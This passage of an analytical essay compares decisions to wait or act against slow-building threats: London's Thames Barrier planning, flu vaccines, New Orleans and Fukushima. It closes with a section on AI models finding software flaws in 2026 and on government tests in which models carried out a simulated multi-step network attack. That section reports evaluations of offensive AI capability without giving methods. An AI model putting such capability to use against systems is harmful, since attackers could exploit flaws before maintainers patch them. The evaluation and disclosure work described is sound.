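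Levees and sea walls take years to build, but a hurricane forecast gives only a few days' warning and the tsunami gave about 50 minutes. Any useful trigger for building therefore had to come from research or land surveys. A few days is enough to evacuate people, however, and Woolley and Shabman include evacuation planning among the decisions that might have changed if the district had shared what it knew.

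## The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Thames Estuary 2100 is the plan for protecting London and the Thames Estuary from the sea until the end of this century. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defences in England, published it with its partners in 2012 and updated it in 2023. Unlike the Corps of Engineers' project in New Orleans, it has fixed dates for reviewing the evidence and for deciding what to build next.

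### From the 1953 flood to the Thames Barrier

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge in the North Sea broke through defences along the east coast of England and killed 307 people, including 58 on Canvey Island in the Thames Estuary. Central London narrowly escaped flooding. The following year, a government committee recommended that engineers look into building a barrier across the Thames that could close against a surge and otherwise let ships through.

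London did not have a flood barrier until 1982. Large ships still used the docks upstream, and for years engineers and shipping interests could not agree on a design with wide enough openings. The problem eased as the docks moved downriver. The government asked the mathematician Hermann Bondi for an independent opinion, and in 1967 he recommended a barrier. Parliament passed the necessary law in 1972, and construction began two years later near Woolwich in east London. The late Queen officially opened the Thames Barrier on 8 May 1984, according to the environment department's post *Coverage of Thames Barrier celebrating 40 years protecting London* (Defra, 2024). Until the barrier was ready, London relied on measures such as flood warnings and higher river walls.

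It took 29 years after the flood for London to get a working barrier, and construction took only about eight of them. London was lucky to escape a major tidal flood in that time. If the chance of one was 1% a year, which is only a guess, the chance of at least one over the 29 years was about 25%.

### Why planners did not order a larger barrier

The engineers designed the barrier to protect London until 2030, allowing for the sea to rise by 8 millimetres a year, according to AP-PLAT's case study *Thames Barrier to Prevent Flood Damage in United Kingdom*. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by only about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, according to the Environment Agency's ten-year review of the plan, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). At that rate, the 38 centimetres of rise that the designers allowed for between 1982 and 2030 would take more than a century.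 The barrier therefore had decades of use left when planners began work on a successor in the 2000s. The agency now expects it to last until 2070, which PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* attributes to better maintenance and revised predictions of sea level.

The planners also did not know how large a new barrier would have to be. They based the plan on a sea level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but designed it to cope with up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a summary of the plan's five-year review in 2016. A barrier built for the smaller rise might be too low within decades, and one built for the larger rise might waste a great deal of money. Sea level changes slowly and tide gauges measure it continuously, so the planners could learn more by waiting.

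By a rough calculation, a larger barrier would have added little at first. The present one protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. If a tide high enough to overwhelm it would cause £80 billion of damage, about a quarter of the value of the homes in the plan's area, the expected loss is £80 million a year. IET, the British engineers' institution, reports that a replacement would cost at least £20 billion. At an interest rate of 3.5%, that comes to £700 million a year, so on these figures a larger barrier is worth having only when the yearly chance of such a flood passes about 1 in 115. Counting deaths and disruption would make it worth having sooner. It will eventually be worth having, because the agency expects sea levels that now occur once a century to occur every year by 2100.

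*Addressing "deep" uncertainty over long-term climate in major infrastructure projects* (Ranger, Reeder and Lowe, 2013) describes the plan's method. Reeder and Lowe had worked on the plan's climate science and planning. The planners began with the decision they had to make and asked how much extra water each possible defence could handle. They then used climate projections to estimate when the water might reach that level, so they could compare defences without first agreeing on a single forecast.

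### How the plan works

The plan is an example of adaptation pathways, an approach that maps several possible sequences of measures and the points at which planners can switch between them. The sequences involve both the barrier and the 330 kilometres of walls and embankments that are also part of London's tidal defences. West of Woolwich, upstream of the barrier, the walls hold back ordinary high tides and the barrier closes against storm tides. Downstream, the barrier gives no protection, so the walls are higher to hold back storm tides.

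For the barrier, the plan keeps seven "end-of-century options" open, as the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains.

| Option | Where | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the present barrier | Woolwich | 1 |
| Store flood water on four marshes, and upgrade the present barrier later | Woolwich and downstream | 1 |
| New barrier with one set of gates | Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, both downstream | 2 |
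| New barrier with two sets of gates, and locks for ships | Long Reach or Gravesend Reach | 2 |
| Add a second set of gates and locks to the present barrier | Woolwich | 1 |

A second set of gates would let the barrier close against many ordinary high tides, because operators could maintain one set while using the other.

The agency checks ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten years. Five of the indicators concern the water and the defences: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls, and how often and how reliably the barriers close. The others cover people and property, erosion, habitats, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk.

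When the evidence changes, the agency keeps the planned wall heights and changes the dates for raising the walls. A wall that needs raising by 50 centimetres will need it when the sea reaches a certain level, and a new projection changes only the estimate of when that will happen. The trigger is therefore a water level, which the agency converts into a year so that builders and councils have a date to work to.

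### Counting back from the limit

The planners find the latest date for a decision by estimating when a defence will stop giving the required protection and subtracting the lead time of its replacement. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives most of the dates below. The lead times for the barrier are the differences between its two dates.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
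|---|---|---|
| New or upgraded barrier working by | 2070 | 2070 |
| Lead time | 20 years | 30 years |
| Choose the option by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Downstream walls raised by | 2040 | 2040 |
| Planning time | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Start planning by | 2035 | 2025–2030 |
| Upstream walls raised by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upstream walls raised again by | 2100 | 2090 |

The result of this subtraction is sensitive to the rate of sea level rise. Suppose a wall has 20 centimetres to spare and takes 15 years to raise. If the sea rises by 4 millimetres a year, the wall will last 50 years and its owner can wait 35 years before starting work. At 10 millimetres a year, the wall will last 20 years and the owner can wait only five. Making the rate two and a half times as high cuts the waiting time to a seventh.

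Underestimating the lead time does similar damage. The 2023 update revised two lead times, both upward, and at least doubled the one for the downstream walls. Planning alone may now take 15 years, in which case it should have begun in 2025, and any construction would have to fit within the same period. Yet the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* gives the agency, councils and owners until 2030 to produce a plan for raising the walls, leaving ten years for everything else.

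### Comparing the options

In 2012, the planners favoured two options, upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When the agency repeated the cost-benefit comparison for the 2023 update, the gaps between options had narrowed greatly, and four came out very similar: the upgrade, the upgrade with flood storage, and a barrier with one set of gates at either downstream site. The storage option needs more reliable flood forecasts than the agency has. Barriers with two sets of gates cost more than current sea level projections justify, although the agency expects to need one by 2120 whatever it builds first.

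The comparison depends on sea level projections. For the update, the agency planned to use the highest of the government's 2018 sea level scenarios, a rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100, and to test the results against other scenarios. A faster rise would favour two sets of gates, because the barrier would have to close more often.

If the four leading options really are nearly equal, waiting to choose among them gains little. Waiting to choose the number of gates could be worth more, because the wrong choice could cost a lot more. Suppose a barrier with one set of gates costs £20 billion, which is the reported minimum. The other costs here are invented: £30 billion for a barrier with two sets, and £15 billion to add a second set to a finished barrier. If we ignore interest and assume an even chance that London will need the second set soon after the barrier opens, choosing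 one set today costs £27.5 billion on average, and choosing two costs £30 billion. A planner who learns before choosing whether London will need the second set pays £25 billion on average, so waiting is worth £2.5 billion. If the chance is only 10%, waiting is worth £0.5 billion.

Woodward, Kapelan and Gouldby (2014) applied real options to a stretch of the estuary in *Adaptive Flood Risk Management Under Climate Change Uncertainty Using Real Options and Optimization*. They used a computer search to find good combinations and timings of flood works across a range of possible futures, and their initial results favoured flexible strategies. This supports the plan's general approach but does not show which barrier to build or when to stop waiting.

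### Why the dates moved

The agency moved the barrier decision from 2050 to 2040 to allow more time for planning and approval before construction. The date by which it needs the new defence did not change. The date for the upstream walls moved as much because of wear on the barrier as because of the height of the sea.

The agency closes the barrier when it forecasts a tide that would otherwise go over the walls upstream. As the sea rises, ordinary high tides will reach that level more often. Each closure stops ships and leaves less time for maintenance, and a barrier that engineers cannot maintain properly may fail to close in a storm. The agency therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Raising the upstream walls by about 50 centimetres lets higher tides pass harmlessly up the river, so the barrier closes less often.

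The ten-year review raised both the projected sea level and the starting point for the average spring tide, the highest of the regular tides. Both changes meant that the barrier would reach its limit sooner. The review also lowered the starting point for the storm tides that matter downstream. That change alone might have allowed a later deadline there, but the agency kept it at 2040. Climate London's *Tackling flood risk* likewise gives more frequent closures as the reason for raising the upstream walls early, while sea level alone was no reason to change the barrier's 2070 date.

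So far, the barrier has rarely come near the limit. When it was built, planners expected it to close two or three times a year. According to PreventionWeb, it closed four times in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and 75 in the 2000s, and has averaged six or seven closures a year since the mid-2000s. The exception was the winter of 2013–14, when it closed 50 times. Record rainfall had filled the Thames, and in such conditions the agency closes the barrier to keep the tide out and leave room for river water, which protects low-lying parts of west London.

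Those river closures are the easiest to give up. The Environment Agency intends to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods by 2035 and to find other protection for the people affected. This would extend the barrier's life without any large construction in the river, but it moves part of the risk to west London. The agency was still analysing the effect on water levels there when it wrote its *West London Communities Information Page*. Better forecasts would also help, since some closures turn out to be unnecessary. The plan assumes that by 2040 every high tide forecast will be accurate to within 20 centimetres, as almost all already were by 2021.

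### Would monitoring notice in time?

In 2016, the five-year review concluded that the estuary was changing broadly as the plan had predicted and that the plan's timings remained appropriate. Sea level had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected, and the number of barrier closures showed no trend. But seven years later, the agency brought one deadline forward by 15 years and another by ten.

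The 2016 reviewers read their measurements correctly. In 2021, the agency still found no statistically significant increase in closures, and the recent rate of sea level rise was similar to the original plan's projection. The agency moved the deadlines because of new projections, a corrected starting point and a longer estimate of lead time. If it had relied on tide gauges alone, it would probably have kept the old dates.

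The gauge records up to 2018 could not show how far the sea would rise by 2100, because most of the projected rise has yet to happen. In the highest scenario the sea rises 1.15 metres by 2100, but it had risen only about 10 centimetres by 2018. To reach 1.15 metres, it would have to rise by almost 13 millimetres a year on average, more than three times the recent rate. The record in 2018 would have looked much the same whether the rise was about to accelerate that much or only a little. The number of barrier closures is an even poorer early sign, because it depends on the weather and varies from none to 50 a year.

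This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on monitoring. If a clear acceleration appeared only in 2050, a barrier with a 30-year lead time would be ready in 2080, ten years after the old one had reached its limit. The agency responds by setting its dates by a high projection and correcting them with measurements. This is more expensive if the sea rises slowly, but most of the extra cost is for early planning, and the agency can move the dates back before it signs construction contracts.

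The monitoring has had gaps. In 2016, the reviewers had no data on waves, could not accurately measure the habitat between the tide lines and had no results for the indicator on land use planning. Updates have also been late. The agency promised the ten-year update for 2022 but published it in April 2023. It planned the next review of the indicators for 2025 and added a summary of that 15-year review to its online collection on 6 August 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). A one-year delay matters little for a 2070 deadline, but it matters more for the downstream walls, which have less time left.

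### Owners, money and land

The Environment Agency can decide when London's walls need to be higher, but it cannot raise most of them itself. It is responsible for maintaining only 12% of the more than 3,000 fixed defences, or 39% by length. The rest belong to other organisations and landowners. In London, an Act of 1879 allows the agency to repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Outside the area the Act covers, it has no express power to make owners maintain their defences. Water can enter through one low section, so a single reluctant owner can reduce the protection that neighbouring walls provide.

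The walls are also ageing faster than the agency expected. Between the five-year and ten-year reviews, the share in the required condition fell from 98.6% to 97.5%, just below the 98% target. The agency wants councils and developers to build higher walls into riverside projects that would go ahead anyway. This is cheaper than rebuilding each wall separately, just as the Year 2000 fault was cheapest to fix when a program was being rewritten for another reason. But developers' timetables depend on the property market, and there may be no new building along some stretches of the river before 2050.

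Nobody has yet secured the money for the whole plan. The IET estimated its cost at £16 billion around the time of the 2023 update, less than the £20 billion or more now reported for the barrier alone. The two figures may use different prices and cover different work, but the gap suggests that the earlier total was too low. The Environment Agency's funding guidance promised an investment strategy by 2025, including proposals for paying for the barrier's replacement. Without that money, a decision in 2040 could not be carried out. The agency's press release *Thames Estuary 2100* valued its programme of work at over £468 million in 2023, about 3% of the £16 billion.

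Keeping several options open also requires land for each. The agency has marked areas of interest of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, though a barrier would take up only part of either. It also needs the marshes for flood storage. Demand for land in the estuary is very high, and one large warehouse in the wrong place could rule out an option without anyone deciding against it. The agency aims to have a land plan by 2030 and the land by 2050. In the meantime, owners may use the land in ways that do not block a future defence.

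Restricting that land is part of the cost of waiting. In the invented example, waiting was worth £0.5 billion if the chance of needing two sets of gates was 10%, so spending more than that to protect every site would be a mistake. The agency could reduce the cost by ruling out a site as soon as the evidence allows, and its review of the options by 2030 is a chance to do so.

### The barrier may wear out early

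In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that London may need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060. Senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers that the gates were closing more often than expected, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site. Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the extra use has made the structure deteriorate faster. The officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035, according to *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), an account of the report by the Russian news agency РИА Новости.

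The officials spoke anonymously, and the agency's published plan still gives 2070. But an outside specialist had already given a similar range. Ivan Haigh, an oceanographer quoted in *Before the flood*, a *Guardian* article reposted on e-mc2.gr, thought the barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if it kept closing for river floods. He was fairly confident it could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped those closures, improved its forecasts and raised London's walls.

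Under the plan, the decision date is the date a new barrier is needed minus the lead time. With a lead time of 30 years, a barrier needed in 2060 requires a decision by 2030, while one needed in 2050 required a decision by 2020. With the 20 years assumed in 2012, the decisions would be due by 2040 and 2030. The lead time can be shorter in an emergency, since the first barrier took about ten years from the Act of Parliament to its first use. But that project followed nearly two decades of argument about the design, and planners should not count on avoiding a similar argument.

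The agency already intends to review the options by 2030. If the officials are right, it should use that review to choose a site and a type of barrier, instead of only shortening the list. It would lose up to ten years of further information about the sea, but that loss is probably small because the leading options are close in cost and benefit. The agency could also postpone the most uncertain decision, whether to install a second set of gates. It already expects that a new barrier at either downstream site could take a second set later, so it could order one set and design the structure to accept the other. Ending the river closures and raising the upstream walls would reduce wear on the present barrier whichever option it chose.

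## What made waiting sound or costly across the cases

The Thames planners can wait because the sea rises slowly and they have fixed dates for deciding. Officials in the other cases seldom had both advantages. In the table, warning time starts at the last clear sign, such as a hurricane forecast, not at the earlier research that pointed to the danger.

| Case | Date of harm known? | Warning time against lead time | Did waiting bring usable information? | Cheap first step taken? | Did the early defence fit? | Judged in advance | Judged in hindsight |
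|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Yes | Decades against years | Yes, from testing, but late | Seldom; little shared testing | Yes, though windows expired | Sound for critical systems, excessive for many others | Few serious failures; size of the waste unknown |
| 1976 swine flu vaccine | No | Close, even with vaccine in store | Yes: no spread by summer | Vaccine ordered, but tied to its use | Never needed | Making it sound, injecting it in October not | Harm without benefit |
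| Antiviral stockpile | No | Weeks against months | Yes, about the drug | Yes: 25% target in 2005 | Yes, against the 2009 virus | First purchase sound, 80% target poorly supported | Mostly unused; effect on deaths disputed |
| 2009 H1N1 vaccine | Roughly: autumn likely | 27 weeks against at least 38 | Yes, after the British order | Yes: contracts and mock-up vaccine | Yes, but late | Early order sound, lack of a break clause not | About 2% of US cases prevented |
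| H5N1 vaccines | No | Unknown | Yes, about dose and strain | Yes: seed viruses, test doses | Untested; first doses weak | Small orders sound, large early stock weak | Open: no pandemic yet |
| New Orleans | No | Days against decades | Yes, but the design stayed the same | No | Partly: walls too low or too weak | Caution over the model defensible, silence not | City flooded |
| Fukushima Daiichi | No | 50 minutes against about four years | Too late: study due in 2012 | No | None built | Delaying the wall defensible, lack of interim measures not | Three meltdowns |
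| Thames Estuary 2100 | Roughly: 2050–2070 | Decades against about 30 years | Yes, slowly | Yes: monitoring, marking land | Yes, so far | Sound, if the 2030 review is used well | Too early to say |

The verdicts are matters of judgement, and those on Y2K and the antivirals are the easiest to dispute. Seven of the eight are split because in each, officials made at least two decisions that deserve different verdicts. TEPCO, for example, had a reasonable case for delaying its sea wall but a poor one for doing without watertight doors. It is therefore usually more useful to ask which parts of the defence could wait than whether a government waited too long.

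### What waiting could teach

Y2K had a fixed date, and a manager could test a program by setting a spare machine's clock forward. The reassuring results about embedded chips came late, but the same tests would have given the same answer in 1997.

Nobody can test next year's influenza virus, because it may not exist yet. Once it appears, scientists learn within weeks whether it spreads, within months how severe it is, and only after millions of injections whether the vaccine has rare side effects. Gauges can measure sea level for decades, but scientists can learn little from the record so far about how fast it will rise later. Research can improve estimates of the yearly chance of a hurricane or tsunami, but waiting will not reveal which year one will strike.

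In most of the cases, officials could plan when they would learn more about the defence, but not about the threat. In 1976 and with the first H5N1 vaccine, they could find out the right dose, and with Tamiflu, they could find out what the unpublished trial reports contained. A government that defers a purchase can use the delay to learn such things even if it learns nothing about the threat. The Thames is an exception, because the most valuable information there is about the sea.

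Bernanke's condition is that uncertainty justifies delay only if it will soon shrink. In practice, someone also has to identify the missing fact, say when it will be known and pay for finding it. TEPCO did this in 2008 by commissioning a study with an expected end date, but its plant still flooded. A good study improves the later decision but gives no protection while it is under way.

### Warning time and lead time

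The cases strongly support the rule that waiting is safe only if the warning time exceeds the lead time. London meets that condition, while New Orleans and Fukushima Daiichi fell far short of it. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the lead time exceeded the warning time by about 11 weeks, and most of the vaccine arrived after the peak.

Y2K shows that a long warning makes it safe to wait but is not in itself a reason to. Programmers had decades of warning, but waiting was still expensive for large organisations because they added more programs with two-digit dates every year.

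Planners also tend to underestimate lead time, which is half of the comparison.

| Task | First estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the New Orleans project | 13 years | About 50 years |
| Vaccinate 160 million Americans in 1976 | 7 weeks | 25 weeks at the best weekly pace achieved |
| Plan and build a new Thames barrier | 20 years | 30 years |
| Plan the raising of the Thames walls downstream | 5 years | 10–15 years |

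The later figures are between one and a half and almost four times the first ones. A planner who waits until the warning time only just exceeds the estimated lead time will be too late if the estimate is wrong by that much.

Neustadt and Fineberg recommend planning backwards from the last intended act through everything it requires, which would catch some of these errors. In Britain in 2009, the last act was an injection in a family doctor's surgery. The doctor first needed a contract, which the government had not negotiated, and filled vials, which required bulk vaccine made from a seed virus. A planner who started from the injection would have reached the missing contract almost at once, while one who started from vaccine production could easily have overlooked it.

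Some lead times shrink when danger becomes visible. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out their vaccinations within two months if swine flu had reappeared, though this was never tested. Congress passed the liability bill in about a week after the deaths in Philadelphia. Fear can speed up legislation, funding and volunteering, but it does little to make vaccine virus grow faster in eggs or a levee settle faster on soft ground. Britain's slow talks with family doctors in 2009 suggest that a visible pandemic does not speed up every negotiation either.

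The other way to close the gap is to get earlier warning. In 2009, a few extra weeks of warning would have been worth as much as cutting the same few weeks from manufacturing. In 2006, the US health department received $5.59 billion in extra funding for pandemic influenza. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Policy Regarding Pandemic-Influenza Vaccines* puts the share for monitoring at 8%, compared with 58% for vaccines and 16% for antiviral drugs. That split may still be reasonable, since monitoring is cheap and some of the vaccine money went toward faster production.

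### A trigger with an owner and a date

Neither the 1976 programme nor the New Orleans project had a trigger for changing course. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a 2008 conference paper on the Thames plan, includes one, which requires planners to review the plan if the indicators move significantly away from its assumptions. The paper also sets each decision point early enough to allow for uncertainty.

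A trigger needs a measurable quantity, as Fineberg explained in *Swine flu of 1976*, an interview he gave to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization early in the 2009 pandemic. Officials call an event "possible" when its chance is one in ten, and the word still applies when the chance has fallen to one in a million, as happened with the official estimate in 1976.

To be sound, waiting also needs a response that somebody has agreed to carry out and pay for. After reviewing the 1976 swine flu programme, GAO recommended setting points at which officials would formally re-evaluate such programmes. Neustadt and Fineberg thought this too weak unless officials also wrote down their assumptions at the start, including how many doses each person would need and how long the injections would take. Funding matters as much as written plans. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2005) reports that a full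 study of stronger hurricane protection for Louisiana would have cost about $8 million and taken at least five years. By March 2005, the Corps had allocated $79,000 to plan the study, about 1% of its full cost, and the President's next budget included nothing for it.

Two cases count against relying on triggers. The Thames deadlines moved because of new research rather than gauge readings, so a plan needs to respond to both. The trigger in Britain's 2009 vaccine contracts, WHO's declaration of Phase 6, was clear but came late. A badly chosen trigger can be worse than none if officials wait for it when they already have reason to act.

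A capable and worried operator can make good decisions without a trigger set in advance. The owner of the Tokai Daini plant raised its wall when the prefecture published a new tsunami estimate, although the owner had apparently not promised to do so. Rules are useful for later years, when the managers have changed and nobody is worried.

### Interim measures

The Fukushima Daiichi case is the strongest argument for interim measures. TEPCO's engineers presented their tsunami calculation in June 2008, and the sea wall would have taken four years to build. Even if TEPCO had approved it that day, it would have been unfinished when the tsunami came in March 2011. Only doors, generators and pumps could have been ready. TEPCO's decision to study the wave before building the wall, which critics attack most, probably made little difference to whether the wall was finished in time.

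London relied on interim measures until its flood barrier was ready, and Britain relied on antiviral drugs during the 2009 flu pandemic until the vaccine arrived. In the early 1980s, according to GAO, the half-built lakefront levees in New Orleans could already protect against a smaller hurricane than the one they were designed for. This partial protection was useful, but residents needed to know how strong a storm the levees could withstand.

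Besides costing money, interim measures make it easier to forget the unfinished work. The clearest example is the Y2K date windows that owners had forgotten by 2020, and London's higher walls may also have eased the pressure for a barrier. An interim measure therefore needs an end date as much as the study it accompanies does.

### Making a defence without using it

When a new virus appeared in 2009, Fineberg applied the main lesson of the 1976 programme. He recommended developing the vaccine at once and deciding later whether to use it, how widely, and who should get it first. Separating development from use is most valuable when the risk lies in using the defence, as it did with a vaccine given to healthy people.

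Holding stock in reserve is less useful once the threat has arrived. In autumn 2009, Americans were queuing for vaccine that manufacturers had not yet bottled, so there was no stock to hold back. It also requires a working delivery system. Britain lost millions of units of its antivirals because local records were poor, and in 1976 clinics were too slow to use all the stored vaccine.

A levee can't be built and held in reserve, because it starts protecting people and restricting the land around it as soon as it is built. The nearest equivalent is to finish the design and secure the site. The Thames Barrier is an unusual sea defence because engineers close it only when the forecast warrants it. Each closure wears the gates, so the agency has to limit its use, much as a health ministry would limit the use of a vaccine with side effects.

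In 1976, WHO recommended a policy of "wait and see" while the United States prepared to vaccinate everyone. In *WHO Knows Best?*, Dehner (2010) examined the conference behind the recommendation and concluded that member states' limited capacity to make vaccine had driven it. Most countries could not have followed the American plan whatever they thought of the risk. The recommendation turned out well, but it is poor evidence that WHO weighed the threat better than Sencer did.

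### How people judge preparedness afterwards

People find it hard to ignore results when they judge decisions. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told volunteers about medical decisions and gambles and how each had turned out. The volunteers rated the same decision more highly when it had ended well, even though they knew they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias. A related error, hindsight bias, leads people to believe they could have predicted an event once they know it happened.

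These biases distort how we judge both acting and waiting. Sencer's order for vaccine looks foolish because no pandemic came, and the Corps' caution over its storm model looks negligent because Katrina did. A good outcome can also make poor judgement look sound, and a sceptic can build a reputation this way. If there are three pandemics a century, someone who predicts every January that none will come that year has about a 74% chance of being right ten times in a row. Fineberg compared such a person to someone who advises against insuring a house this year because it will not burn down.

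Voters may also lead officials to defer defences even when the case for building them is good. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American government spending with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. It estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

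More recent work disputes that conclusion. Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, and a majority wanted more spent on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. They also examined referendums, which partly answers the objection that people say one thing in a survey and do another. Both findings could be true, because people consider prevention directly in a survey or referendum, while in a general election they weigh a levee that held against everything else the government did.

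Even if voters do value prevention, officials in these cases expected different kinds of blame. The 1976 vaccine and many Y2K repairs had a public deadline and a frightening story, and officials feared being blamed for doing nothing. Subsidence in New Orleans and a disputed forecast at Fukushima had neither, and managers there worried about cost, delay and lawsuits. There are too few cases to be sure, but they suggest that publicity may push officials to do too much, and that they may do too little about obscure threats, whatever the size of the threat.

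### What eight cases cannot settle

Four of the eight cases concern influenza and three concern water, and most took place in the United States, Britain or Japan. The selection also depended on detailed records, which usually exist because a minister, a parliament or an agency ordered an inquiry after something went wrong.

Studying only disasters can greatly distort what we learn about waiting. Suppose 600 governments each face a threat that has a one in five chance of being real. Of these, 500 wait with a 90% chance of a timely warning, and 100 wait with a 50% chance. Disaster strikes about ten governments in each group. Investigators who studied only those 20 disasters would see equal numbers from each group, and might conclude that waiting with good warning is as dangerous as waiting with poor warning. The disaster rate is about 2% in the first group and 10% in the second, but the 490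 or so governments in the first group that came to no harm would have left few documents.

Nearly every verdict also depends on a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and several of these claims are disputed. Woolley and Shabman think it unlikely that the Corps could have studied, funded and built higher defences by 2005 even if it had shared its doubts in the 1990s. The American watchdog group POGO argued in *Flu vaccine shortage* that recombinant vaccine, which is made without eggs, could have supplied perhaps tens of millions of doses in time for the 2009 wave. That claim is doubtful, since American regulators did not license a flu vaccine of this type until 2013.

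Governments did not weigh the costs and benefits of their Y2K repairs afterwards, and Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* reports that no private or academic body had either. Quiggin's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) called the official evaluations "embarrassingly skimpy". Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event that hardly anyone had changed their mind, as one would expect when neither side has new evidence.

The best histories guard against hindsight. Woolley and Shabman relied on dated documents so that they would not explain a decision by something officials learned later. Neustadt and Fineberg sought three to five accounts of each important meeting, and still warned that "there were many truths then, all imperfectly recalled". These methods give more reliable evidence of what officials knew, but they cannot show how a different decision would have turned out.

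Experts have been misled before by rules drawn from a handful of events, such as the 11-year cycle of pandemics, which Fineberg notes proved to have no predictive value. He also recalled, in ProPublica's *Our goal should be to crush the curve*, that Neustadt taught policymakers to ask exactly how the present is like and unlike a past case. One difference that matters when applying these cases elsewhere is that a person attacking a computer system can watch its defences and strike when they are weakest, while viruses, storms and old programs cannot.

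## Software flaws found by AI in 2026

In April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic decided not to release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, to give them a chance to repair its flaws before attackers had similar tools.

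### A head start for defenders

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, steal data or take over the machine. Many flaws survive for years because few people have the skill to find them. Anthropic said in its launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that one of its AI models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

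Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. In June, the company added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

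The restricted release was an interim measure, because it gave people time to fix flaws but didn't fix any itself. The warning time ran from the announcement until attackers could use a comparable model. The lead time ran from finding a flaw to protecting the software's users. In that time, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it to the program's maintainers and write an update that repairs it, called a patch, which users then have to install.

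Anthropic said that it would make models of this class generally available once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, but its announcements gave no date or measurable test. On 6 October, it opened a wider programme with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify, and moved Glasswing's members into it.

### How quickly other models caught up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). The programmer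 Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general release.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on the test network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models reliably. The network has no staff or software defending it, and the attacker starts inside it, so the results don't show how either model would fare against a well-defended company.

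A generally available model is still partly under its developer's control. OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5.5, block dangerous requests and ban users. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. The date when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview therefore probably matters more to defenders than the date when a rival company's closed model does.

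In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concluded that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the 7-month figure comes from the simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders.

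If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned that its results could not predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Evidence from July suggests that open models had not yet caught up. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released that month, performed significantly below the newest closed models in a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

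Anthropic's estimate was longer. In June, it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. A cautious planner would have used the earliest of these dates, because estimates in this field had been getting shorter. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two models it tested in the spring exceeded even that trend.

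### Finding outpaced repair

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser is the best evidence that a head start can work. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that one release in April fixed 271 flaws the model had found, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and the company described long working days.

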